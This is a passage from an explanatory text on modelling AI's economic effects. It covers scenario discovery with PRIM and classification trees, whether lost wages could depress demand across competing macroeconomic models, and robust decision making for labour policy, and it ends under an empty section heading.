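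The box with 12 futures is a reasonable choice. It has only two limits, a capital supply elasticity of 1 or less and a gain per task of 0.45 or less (a cost saving of at most 36 percent). Adding the limit on automation would raise the density from 92 to 100 percent but reduce the coverage from 85 to 62 percent.

A common test of a limit calculates the chance that the box would contain at least as many futures of interest if the limit made no difference. Without the limit on automation, the density is 11/12, so the probability of eight falls in eight futures by chance is (11/12)⁸ = 0.50. The same test gives about 2 percent for the limit on the gain and under 1 percent for the limit on capital. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the 36 futures form a complete grid rather than a random sample, but they support keeping the limits on the gain and capital and dropping the one on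 automation.

Automation still matters to wages. All three automation shares are fairly high, and within the box almost any of them is enough to lower the average wage. The new-task ratio matters too, but it can't appear in the box because the analyst fixes it. If AI creates no new tasks for people, the average wage falls in 20 of the 36 futures. If it creates one new task for every two it automates, the wage falls in 7 of them.

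### Why scarce capital and small gains lower the wage

Automation raises the rental price of capital even when it saves little money, and in this model each 1 percent increase in the rental price lowers the wage by two thirds of a percent. Wages rise only if the savings from AI are larger than that loss.

Suppose AI does 12 percent of the economy's work, as in the substantial scenario, with an automation share of 0.75 and a capital supply elasticity of 1. The paper's approximate equations then give these results:

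| | Gain per task 0.30 | Gain per task 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of cheaper tasks on the wage | +3.6% | +9.6% |
| Rise in the rental price of capital | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Effect of dearer capital on the wage | −6.2% | −6.4% |
| Change in the average wage | −2.6% | +3.2% |

The cost of scarce capital is almost the same in both columns, but the better AI saves enough to cover it. Wages also do better when capital is more plentiful. With a gain of 0.30 and an elasticity of 3, the rental price rises by only about 4.5 percent and the wage rises by 0.6 percent.

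Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call technology of the first kind "so-so" automation. An automated phone line that costs almost as much as the staff it replaced would be an example, because the staff lose the work and the company's customers gain very little. At least in this model, mediocre AI is therefore worse for workers as a group than excellent AI, for a given amount of AI use.

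Exposure and adoption, two of the main sources of variance in the productivity gain, do not appear in the condition for falling wages. To a first approximation, they affect the size of the change in the average wage but not its direction. An economist asking whether AI will lower the average wage should therefore look at how quickly investors can build data centres and how much money firms save on automated work, as well as how many firms use AI.

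### Checking the result against the full model

The condition is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only when AI's effects are small. Under the paper's exact equations, again with AI doing 12 percent of the economy's work, wages fall in 18 of the same 36 futures instead of 13. This calculation assumes full employment and leaves out AI's small effect on research. The exact thresholds are 20 to 34 percent higher than the approximate ones for the two smaller gains and about twice as high for a gain of 0.80.

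The average wage falls in all 12 of the futures in the box, so the box's density rises to 100 percent, while its coverage drops to 67 percent. The six falls outside the box all have an automation share of at least 0.75, so automation is more important in the exact solution than in the approximation.

The amount of AI use also affects the direction of the change once it is large. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the approximate threshold for the capital supply elasticity is 0.96, but the exact one is about 2.1. Someone who relied on the approximation would expect a slight rise in the average wage at an elasticity of 1. Korinek and colleagues ran the full model with that value and found a fall of 9.2 percent. Their results for 2030, relative to the path without AI except where the table gives a rate of return, are:

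| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Substantial: GDP | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | 9.7% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Extreme: GDP | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: net return on capital, per year | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

GDP rises in every column, including the one in which the average wage falls. Wages can fall relative to the path without AI and still be higher than today, because in the model they would grow by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2030 without AI. In the extreme scenario with scarce capital, however, the paper reports that the average wage also falls in absolute terms.

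The first column is only as credible as its assumption that the elasticity is 1. At that value, the capital stock grows by about 9 percent when the net return rises by one percentage point, compared with 26 percent at the paper's preferred value of 3. The paper derived its 3 from another study's long-run value, but much of the evidence suggests that the supply of capital is less responsive than that, and the economy in that study takes decades to adjust fully. Delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid or a shortage of chips would also weaken the paper's argument that investors can add computing equipment quickly.

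Korinek and colleagues also varied wage rigidity. The 36 futures leave it out because the condition assumes full employment. The last row of this table is an illustrative calculation that multiplies their average wage by the share of the labour force in work.

| Extreme scenario, by wage rigidity | 0 (flexible) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage of people in work | 1.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
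| Wage in cognitive occupations | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | 2.8% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 70.1% | 33.6% | 25.8% | 21.1% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Total labour income | 2.3% | 0.5% | −0.6% | −1.4% |

When pay is more rigid, the average wage is higher, but it excludes the unemployed, and total labour income is lower. An analyst who searched this table for futures with a lower average wage would find none. A search for lower cognitive wages would find three, and a search for lower labour income would find the two columns with the most rigid pay.

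### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, usually grown with CART (classification and regression trees). The tree splits the futures into two groups at the value of one input that best separates the futures of interest from the rest. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way until they are pure enough or too small to split further. Unlike PRIM, which concentrates on one box at a time, a tree assigns every future to a group.

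For the 36 wage futures, a tree makes the same first two cuts as the chosen box. It separates the gain of 0.80 from the smaller gains, and then elasticities of 1 or less from higher ones. If it continues until every group is pure, it captures all 13 falls with a density of 100 percent. But the result is a poor summary because it needs four separate boxes, one of which contains a single future.

ter Horst and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave both methods artificial data with a known answer. The futures of interest formed a rectangle tilted at 45 degrees, with some noise at the edges. PRIM produced one box with 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density. CART used three boxes and reached 70 percent coverage and 86 percent density. For a shape like a barbell, PRIM used two boxes (68 and 93 percent) and CART used four (77 and 90 percent). The tree had no decisive advantage in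 either case, and it offers no sequence of boxes to choose from. It does run without supervision, which makes it harder for an analyst to pick the box that tells a preferred story.

### A published application: the cost of renewable fuel

Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert used scenario discovery in 2010 to examine a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would be unacceptably expensive. Their data cover 882 futures with nine uncertain inputs, and the cost is too high in 89 of those futures.

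EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package for exploratory modelling, repeats the analysis on the original data. If PRIM peels until every future in the box is too expensive, the box covers only 51 percent of the expensive futures and has limits on six inputs. Bryant and Lempert preferred an earlier box in the sequence, which in the rerun has 75 percent coverage, 77 percent density and four limits:

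| Input | Range tested | Range in the box | Chance result if the limit made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | Below 756 | Almost 0 |
| Response of transport demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.2 | Almost 0 |
| Price of biomass beyond the cheap supply, $ per ton | 90 to 200 | Above 150 | Almost 0 |
| Cost of producing biofuel, $ per unit | 67 to 134 | Above 73 | 16% |

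The limit on production cost excludes only the lowest tenth of its range and fails the test. Removing it adds eight futures to the box, one of them expensive, so coverage rises to 76 percent and density falls to 72 percent. The remaining three limits form a coherent scenario. The policy costs too much when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative supply is expensive, and drivers barely cut back as fuel prices rise.

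The guide also repeats the search on ten random resamples of the data. The three main limits appear in all ten, and the limit on production cost appears in nine. That limit failed the other test, so the two checks can disagree and the analyst still has to use judgement. PRIM found no acceptable second box for the 21 expensive futures outside the first, so almost a quarter of the expensive futures have no simple explanation. A government that guarded against the discovered scenario would still be exposed to them.

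CART divides the same data into eight groups. The best two together contain 83 percent of the expensive futures, and 57 percent of the futures in those two groups are expensive. None of CART's splits uses the supply of cheap biomass, although PRIM restricted that input in every resample. Both methods identify weak demand response and expensive alternative biomass.

An analyst can mark the futures in which a plan succeeds as well as those in which it fails. Lempert describes a study of a transport plan for the Sacramento region in California, in which analysts marked the futures where the plan met all its goals for mobility, equity and emissions by 2035. The factors that best separated those futures from the rest were cars' fuel efficiency and how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth.

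### When a box misleads

PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the inputs' axes, but the boundary between rising and falling wages is sloped. A smaller gain can lower the wage even when capital is somewhat more plentiful, and no single box can represent that trade-off. Auping (2018), in *Modelling Uncertainty*, concludes that PRIM does not work properly for non-linear models. He suggests searching over quantities calculated inside the model instead of the raw inputs.

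This works well for the wage example. The automation share times one minus the new-task ratio is the net share of AI's work that people lose. Dividing that share by the gain per task gives a combined ratio. A box in which the combined ratio is at least 1.25 and the capital supply elasticity is at most 1 contains ten futures. Wages fall in all ten under the approximate condition, so the density is 100 percent, and the coverage is 77 percent. With the raw inputs, the box with 100 percent density needs three limits and has only 62 percent coverage. The disadvantage is that readers have to understand the combined ratio.

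Boxes can also be unstable. PRIM chooses the best slice at each step without reconsidering the whole sequence, so it can end up with a box that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) describes this problem and addresses it by combining many searches on randomly altered data.

In the wage example, a different result in one future is enough to change the box. With a gain of 0.30, an automation share of 0.5 and an elasticity of 2, the wage rises slightly because the elasticity is above the threshold of 1.5 (1.8 in the exact solution). If a small change to the model turned that rise into a fall, PRIM's third cut would remove the gain of 0.45 instead of the elasticity of 2. The box would then contain nine futures, all with falling wages, and its description would change from "scarce capital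 and small or medium gains" to "small gains, unless capital is plentiful". Both descriptions are true of the data, but they would lead readers to worry about different things.

The analyst's definition of a bad outcome matters at least as much. Zero is a natural dividing line for a change in wages, but an analyst could instead mark the futures in which workers receive less than half of what they would gain if capital were unlimited. By the paper's approximate formula, that happens in 29 of the 36 futures, including all 12 with a gain of 0.30. The date matters too, because an average wage that dipped in 2028 and recovered by 2030 would not count as a fall here. Auping notes that it is often difficult to sort whole paths over time into types.

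The ranges also limit what a box can show. The grid includes no gain below 0.30, but the range from the survey of US adults goes down to 0.09. With a gain of 0.09 and an automation share of 0.5, the approximate threshold is 6.4, so the average wage would fall even at the paper's capital supply elasticity of 3. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the box that wages fall only if capital is scarce.

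Finally, density is not a probability, just as the share of futures in which a policy works is not. A density of 92 percent means only that the wage falls in 11 of the 12 combinations the analyst chose to include. If the analyst adds an automation share of 0.25 to the grid, the box gains four more futures, and the wage falls in only one of them, so the density drops to 75 percent.

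## When the model itself is in doubt: does lost income reduce demand?

Scenario discovery can find only the futures its model can produce, and Korinek and colleagues' model has no link between lost wages and spending. Its prices adjust freely and buyers take whatever the economy can make, so waiters never lose their jobs in any run because laid-off office workers have stopped eating out.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations belong in a model. Sampling inputs cannot reveal it, because every run uses the same equations. A model that omits the link between lost wages and lost sales in effect sets the strength of that link to zero in every future. Sobol' indices and PRIM boxes cannot expose the omission, because they detect only the effects of inputs that vary. An analyst needs a model that includes the link to test whether it matters.

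### Three meanings of demand

Economists use the word "demand" for at least three things, and arguments about AI often confuse them:

- how customers respond to a lower price, for example whether people buy 5 or 30 percent more legal advice when it becomes 10 percent cheaper;
- total spending in the economy, by households, firms and governments together;
- firms' demand for labour, meaning how many workers employers want at a given wage.

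In Korinek and colleagues' model, customers shift their spending between tasks as the tasks' costs change, and firms' demand for labour falls in cognitive occupations. But the model rules out the possibility that lost income could reduce total spending below what the economy can produce.

### How lost wages could lead to more lost jobs

The best-known statement of the worry is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an investment memo written as if in June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had gripped Wall Street. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen by 38 percent. Companies replace staff with AI, the displaced workers spend less, and the companies that sold to them cut costs by buying more AI. CitriniResearch calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake", but presents it as a scenario, not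 a prediction.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why firms would automate even if they foresaw the lost demand. With their illustrative values, a job costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30, so the firm saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay, from a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market, the firm that cut the job bears only $5 of that loss.

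Each additional job is harder to automate, and every firm keeps automating until the next job would cost $65 to integrate. The seven firms would make more total profit if they all stopped at $35. But a firm that stopped early would give up its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs.

This result is weaker than the memo's. Output doesn't fall in the model, because each task still yields one unit whoever does it, and the value of sales falls only because prices do. In the basic version, wages never change and owners buy nothing from the industry. The trap remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions. But it concerns one industry's sales, and a slump requires a fall in spending across the economy.

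For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
2. Owners spend a smaller part of it than workers would have.
3. Investment does not make up the difference.
4. Economic policy does not offset what remains.

The loop breaks if any one of them is false. The blog Noahpinion points out that the memo combines a claim about which jobs AI will disrupt with a separate claim about how that would affect the whole economy, so a reader can expect mass office layoffs and still doubt that a slump would follow.

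### Who receives the income, and how much of it they spend

Income moves towards owners in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980.

But total labour income still ends up higher than it would be without AI, by 1.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.5 percent in the extreme one, so workers as a group could go on spending as before. If capital is scarce, with a supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3, the paper's results imply that labour income in the extreme scenario is about 17 percent lower than it would be without AI.

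Some critics of the memo doubt that owners would keep so much of the gain. In one of the memo's examples, the delivery company DoorDash loses its profit margins as AI helps new competitors enter. Barro, replying in the newsletter Very Serious, argues that this money has to go to someone, whether customers who pay less, drivers who earn more or restaurants that make higher profits, and that all of them can spend what they gain. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) also suggests that the machines' owners might not collect the whole surplus, and that regions with energy and data centres might become much richer instead.

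The claim that owners spend less of each extra dollar has better support. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents the main formal model of the feedback. It treats the richest tenth of households as the owners because they hold most US capital. Following earlier research on how the rich save, it assumes that owners spend about 1 cent of each extra dollar of wealth, or roughly 18 cents of each extra dollar of income at the model's 5.5 percent return. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* assumes nearly the same figure for owners, 20 cents, and 90 cents for workers.

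These habits might change if AI produced many new products. Artificial light became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s. People didn't buy 40,000 times as much of it, but once they had enough, they went on to buy air conditioning and foreign travel, as Imas acknowledges. According to Marginal Revolution, the same should happen with AI, and people who feel wealthier will also spend more.

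### Whether investment or policy fills the gap

Money that owners save still creates demand if someone borrows it to build a data centre. CitriniResearch argues that firms' spending on AI would replace payroll instead of adding to it. In its example, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million. But the $15 million difference goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if prices fall, and the effect on demand depends on whether they spend or invest it.

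Imas has calculated that in an extreme case, where labour's share of income fell from 60 to 5 percent, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output from falling. Imas considers such an increase unrealistic unless profitable projects become far more plentiful.

When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until the two match, and central banks can speed this up. Fornaro and Wolf therefore simulate the same automation shock in the same model under two central bank policies. In both cases, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent. Output eventually rises by 10 percent, led by investment, if the central bank keeps everyone in work, but falls by 7 percent if it holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant.

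Workers in the model spend everything they earn, so firms can sell all their output only if owners' consumption and investment together equal owners' income. At a fixed interest rate, this is true at only one level of capital income, the level before the shock. If output was 100 and capital's share rises from 40 to 43 percent, capital income stays at 40 and output falls to 93. Investment does not make up the shortfall, because automation makes capital more useful but weak sales make it less useful, and the two effects cancel out.

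Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to the better outcome. Early on, automation reduces demand for labour, so full employment requires lower wages relative to prices. Employers are slow to cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise and the central bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, when the building boom fades, workers' smaller share of income holds back spending. The interest rate needed for full employment may then be below zero, and central banks cannot easily set rates that low. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, add that monetary policy affects spending across the whole economy and cannot target the sector that AI has hit.

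Marginal Revolution counters that people would invest any money the Federal Reserve created, some of it in AI. On this view, interest rates lose their power to stimulate demand only when the prospects for investment and consumption are very poor, which would be unlikely in a world full of new products. Fornaro and Wolf themselves do not predict a slump, or even call it the most likely outcome. Governments can also support incomes directly.

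Their experiment still shows that the disagreement is about how the central bank responds. With the same AI and the same thrifty owners, the economy booms under one central bank's policy and slumps under the other's.

### The extreme scenario as an accounting exercise

This illustrative calculation uses figures from Korinek and colleagues but does not come from their paper. Output in 2030 without AI is set at 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario, output is 132.4 and labour income is still close to 60, so owners' income rises by about 32.6, to 72.6. If owners spend or invest 80 percent of that increase, they leave about 6.5 unspent. Firms then have unsold output worth about 5 percent of the total, before prices and policy respond.

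Spending of about 126 is still far above 100, so the first round makes the boom smaller without causing a slump. But firms that cannot sell 6.5 of their output produce less, incomes fall by the same amount, and spending falls again. If workers spend all their wages and the income shares stay the same, each fall is 89 percent as large as the one before, and output is below 100 after seven rounds. Output stops falling only at 73, when capital income is back at 40 and owners have no extra income to hold back. If owners spent or invested 95 percent of their extra income, output would fall much more slowly but to the same level.

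That end point requires interest rates, prices and habits to stay the same while output falls by 45 percent from its peak, and few economists would defend that assumption.

The scenario's capital stock is also inconsistent with the shortfall. By 2030 it is 56.3 percent larger than without AI. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of output. Owners' additional income in 2030 is about a third of one year's output, so even if they had invested all their gains since 2024, they could not have paid for the extra capital. The rest would have to come from lower consumption or from foreign investors. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance, so they do not specify how output divides between consumption and investment.

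An economy that was building so much would have too much spending rather than too little. Without that building, spending might fall short, but the economy could not produce 132.4. The feedback argument is therefore more plausible for the years after an investment boom than for the boom itself, which is also the order of events in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation.

### The same AI in three sets of equations

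To compare models, an analyst has to give them the same inputs, which usually means converting one model's inputs into the other's terms. Fornaro and Wolf describe automation with a single number, the share of tasks that capital performs. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of people's work, automates 90 percent of that and creates no new tasks, so workers lose 27 percent of their tasks. Since workers performed 60 percent of all tasks, capital's share of tasks rises by about 16 points, from 40 to 56 percent. Korinek and colleagues' full model gives a capital share of 54.8 percent, which is close enough for a comparison.

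The next table shows the results of putting the income shares from the three scenarios into the other two sets of equations. The row for Imas uses his simplest model, which has no investment, and leaves out any extra buying that lower prices would cause. The results are illustrative, except those of Korinek and colleagues.

| Output, with 100 as the level without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
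|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, % of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Korinek and colleagues | 101.6 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Fornaro and Wolf, fixed real interest rate | 98.5 | 91.1 | 73.0 |
| Imas, no investment | 98.9 | 93.3 | 78.6 |

More powerful AI raises output in the first model and lowers it in the other two. In the extreme scenario, changing the equations changes the result by up to 59 points, almost twice the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model. The lower rows are simplified cases meant to isolate a mechanism, so they mark the far end of the range and are not competing forecasts.

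Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. How far depends on how much more people buy when prices drop. In his numerical example, lower prices raise baseline consumption (the part that does not depend on income) only from 38 to 40. Output then shrinks once the labour share falls below 57 percent, which already happens in the substantial scenario. To keep output at 100 in the extreme scenario, baseline consumption would have to rise by 27 percent. His other reasons are stronger: AI will take time to spread, people will find new things to buy, and governments would probably step in before output fell.

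### A simulation of customers' response to lower prices

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) uses a simulation to show why it matters which kind of demand an economist means. It models a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. People find vacancies slowly, while AI systems see every vacancy at once. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a worker if replacing them with AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. In the main version, AI costs 70 percent of the human wage. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without, using matching random numbers, and compared the results.

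The input that mattered most was the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Price elasticity of demand | Extra unemployment, percentage points | 95% interval | AI's share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 to 8.0 | 36% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 32% |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every row. Where customers respond strongly, firms expand and people keep most of their jobs, so AI's share of the work is a very poor guide to how many people it displaces. Unemployment also rises less when AI is cheaper. When AI costs as much as a person, firms have no reason to expand, and unemployment rises by 9.2 points even though they dismiss nobody, because AI fills more of the vacancies.

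As Fofanah says, the percentages do not apply to any real economy. About 32 percent of the simulated workers are unemployed after AI arrives, most of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Wages are fixed, so lower pay cannot save jobs. The model also requires an elasticity above 1, which rules out products like artificial light, on which people end up spending less as the price falls.

Most importantly, customers' willingness to buy in the model does not depend on how many people have lost their jobs, so the simulation cannot test whether lost wages reduce total spending. A headline such as "AI causes little unemployment when demand is high" would be easy to misread.

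### GATE: when investment drives automation

Korinek and colleagues choose paths for exposure and adoption and feed them into their model. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, instead treats AI progress as a result of investment as well as a cause of growth. The economy invests in chips, data centres and research, the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. The 2030 scenarios mostly leave out this loop.

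In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to give a representative household the most valuable consumption over time. This design removes the feedback from lost wages to demand, because there are no separate workers and owners who could spend differently, and all savings go into investment. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers: either they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they all leave the labour force for good.

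GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain how far automation can go. The planner considers several curves that link computing power to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gives a 50 percent probability to full automation, 30 percent to a ceiling at 60 percent of tasks and 20 percent to a ceiling at 30 percent. Once AI can do more than 30 percent of tasks, the planner discards the lowest curve and rescales the rest, so the probability of full automation rises to 50/80, or 62.5 percent. Until then, the planner invests more cautiously because of the uncertainty.

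In every run, however, the true curve is the one that reaches full automation, because the modellers wanted to study the transition to AI that can do all work. The setting shows how doubt delays investment, but it cannot show what happens if the doubters are right and automation stops at 60 percent after heavy investment. It also covers only one relationship in the model, and no setting allows for weak spending.

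### Making the equations an input

One remedy is to treat the choice of equations as another uncertain input, as GATE's users do when they choose between its two labour markets. The analyst adds a switch that selects a model, samples the switch's setting along with the other inputs, and analyses all the runs together.

The table of three models shows what this can reveal. Take the six results for Korinek and colleagues and for Fornaro and Wolf, and give each equal weight. The choice of equations explains 55 percent of the variance in output by itself. The choice between the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios explains less than 1 percent, because its effects in the two models almost cancel out. The remaining 45 percent or so is an interaction, since the amount of AI matters a great deal once the equations are known. (These shares are illustrative and, like all such indices, depend on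 which cases the analyst includes.)

The truth may lie between the two models, so an analyst could replace the switch with an input for the share of the spending shortfall that investment, prices and policy together offset. At 100 percent, output equals Korinek and colleagues' result, and at zero it equals Fornaro and Wolf's result with a fixed interest rate. If output changes linearly between these results, AI raises output when the share is above 45 percent in the extreme scenario, 48 percent in the modest one and 52 percent in the substantial one. Economists who disagree about the rest of the models could then discuss whether central banks and investors would offset about half of the shortfall.

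Whichever method the analyst uses, they should report the results separately for each model. In the extreme scenario, the two models give 132.4 and 73, and the average is about 103, a result that neither model produces. Separate results also let readers set aside a model whose assumptions they reject.

### When agreement between models means little

Imas reviewed a collection of forecasts of AI-driven growth, from cautious economists to Elon Musk, and found that every one was positive. But Imas found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind the forecasts. A model that assumes buyers take everything the economy can produce will not predict a slump from weak spending, so agreement among many such models adds no evidence about whether one will happen.

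In *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, Gries and Naudé (2018) observed that most growth models of AI dealt only with supply, and added limits on demand to one of them. Eight years later, Fornaro and Wolf say much the same of recent work, including the papers by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. Those two forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but both leave out the link from lost income to demand, so together they may not cover the whole range of possibilities.

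Models that include demand can mislead in the same way. In the extreme scenario, Fornaro and Wolf's equations give an output of 73 and Imas's give 79. These figures do little to confirm each other, because both sets of equations assume that owners spend less than workers, and neither version lets interest rates fall. Agreement between models that differed on these points would be better evidence, for example if a model with thrifty owners and a central bank that can cut interest rates also produced a slump.

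## Robust decision making: comparing policies across thousands of futures

A finance ministry has to decide whether to expand unemployment insurance, tax automation or wait, even if it cannot tell whether Korinek and colleagues' equations or Fornaro and Wolf's are more accurate. Robust decision making is a procedure for making such choices. Analysts test each proposed policy in every simulated future, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then redesign it.

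### The steps

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials and the people affected list the uncertainties they cannot control, the policies they could adopt, the model that links the two, and the measures of success.
2. **Run every policy in every future.** With 81 policies and 1,000 futures, this takes 81,000 runs. All the policies face the same futures, so any difference in results within a future comes from the policies.
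3. **Find where each policy fails**, usually with scenario discovery.
4. **Revise.** Analysts change the policies to deal with those failures, or add new ones, and run the model again.
5. **Compare the trade-offs** between the policies that remain, and leave the choice to the officials.

Predict-then-act analysis requires people to agree on the assumptions before it can rank policies. In robust decision making, people who disagree about the assumptions can start from the policies and ask what conditions would make each one fail. Officials often change their goals or options once they see the answers, so the analysis usually takes more than one round.

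Korinek and colleagues' results for the extreme scenario are enough to illustrate steps 2 to 4 with a small example, although the programme and test in the example are not from their paper. Suppose a government plans to start paying displaced office workers once total unemployment passes 5 percent.

| Wage rigidity | 0 (flexible) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
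| Cognitive wage, relative to the path without AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | 2.8% |
| Does unemployment above 5% start the programme? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a cognitive wage more than 10% down start it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The programme fails in the first column. Office workers there have lost two fifths of their pay, but nearly everyone has a job, so the payments never begin. A revised programme that starts when either condition holds would work in all four columns. It would be harder to run, because nobody can observe the path without AI and officials would have to estimate it from earlier trends.

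In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.6 percent and wages for cognitive work are down 0.3 percent, so neither condition starts the programme. Lowering the unemployment threshold to 4.5 percent would start it, but many ordinary slowdowns unrelated to AI would then start it too. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the government minds paying for the programme when it isn't needed.

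### Regret, maximin and satisficing

Step 5 needs a rule for comparing policies, and the choice of rule can decide which policy ranks first. In this invented example, higher numbers are better and the figures in brackets are regrets.

| Policy | Mild future | Middling future | Severe future | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | −8 (8) | −8 | 8 |
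| Large fixed programme | 4 (6) | 5 (1) | 0 (0) | **0** | 6 |
| Programme triggered by unemployment | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | −1 (1) | −1 | **2** |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result that any available policy achieves in the same future:

regret = best result in that future − this policy's result

In the mild future the best result is 10, so the fixed programme, which achieves 4, has a regret of 6. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the trigger. A government that chose it would never be more than 2 points short of what it could have had.

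Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case. The fixed programme never falls below 0, so it wins narrowly. The trigger does twice as well in the mild future, but this does not affect the maximin choice.

Satisficing means setting a minimum acceptable result and preferring the policy that reaches it in the most futures. If the minimum is 0, the fixed programme passes in all three futures and each of the others in two. If it is 5, the trigger passes in two futures and each of the others in one. Because the preferred policy changes with the minimum, officials have to justify the minimum as carefully as anything else in the analysis.

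Someone who is 90 percent sure of the mild future, and gives the other two 5 percent each, can calculate expected values. No new programme has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 − 0.05 × 8 = 8.8, compared with 7.45 for the trigger and 3.85 for the fixed programme. Given those beliefs, no new programme is the best choice. Robust decision making does not prove otherwise, but it can show how far the beliefs would have to move to change that choice. If the middling future stays at 5 percent, the trigger has the highest expected value when the probability of the severe future is between 20 and 77 percent.

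People whose estimates lie anywhere between those two figures can therefore agree on the trigger. The 90 percent optimist might also accept it as insurance, because it lowers expected value by 1.35 points but improves the worst possible result from −8 to −1.

With thousands of futures, a policy's largest regret may come from one unusual combination of inputs, so analysts often use a high percentile of regret instead. For example, they may use the level that the policy's regret exceeds in only a tenth of the futures.

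### The RAND study of automation policy

The clearest published application of robust decision making to AI is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report on how governments could keep growth up and inequality down while competition with China speeds the spread of AI.

Sytsma's model has two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation displaces human labour, as when a warehouse buys robots to pack boxes that people used to pack. Vertical automation improves processes that are already automated, as when the warehouse makes its existing robots faster. Sytsma combined incentives and disincentives for automation into 81 policy packages.

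Sytsma tested each policy package across thousands of futures. The uncertain inputs included automation rates, the size of productivity improvements, and how strongly tasks complement one another in production, meaning how much more of one task the economy needs when it does more of another. Sytsma compared the packages on annual growth in income and inequality, on regret, and on robustness, defined here as the share of futures in which a package achieves a desired outcome.

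All the best-performing packages include strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever objective Sytsma used to rank them. These incentives may not be enough by themselves, since the packages also address horizontal automation in different ways. Comprehensive packages strongly encourage both kinds, while targeted packages favour improvements to existing automation and moderate the spread of new automation.

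The choice between comprehensive and targeted support depends mainly on how difficult it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. The speed of spread probably matters because subsidizing something firms would do anyway adds little growth. Knowing these conditions is more useful to a government than a single winning package would be, because officials can watch how fast automation is spreading and adjust.

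Sytsma also varied the growth target. Several approaches can deliver moderate growth, but the options narrow sharply as the target rises. Transformative growth requires increasingly specific technology and policies, even if the government accepts more inequality. Sytsma therefore recommends strongly encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation, particularly if the aim is at least to match past growth while managing inequality. Sytsma suggests doing this through existing institutions such as tax rules, professional standards and labour organisations.

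### How much depends on Sytsma's model

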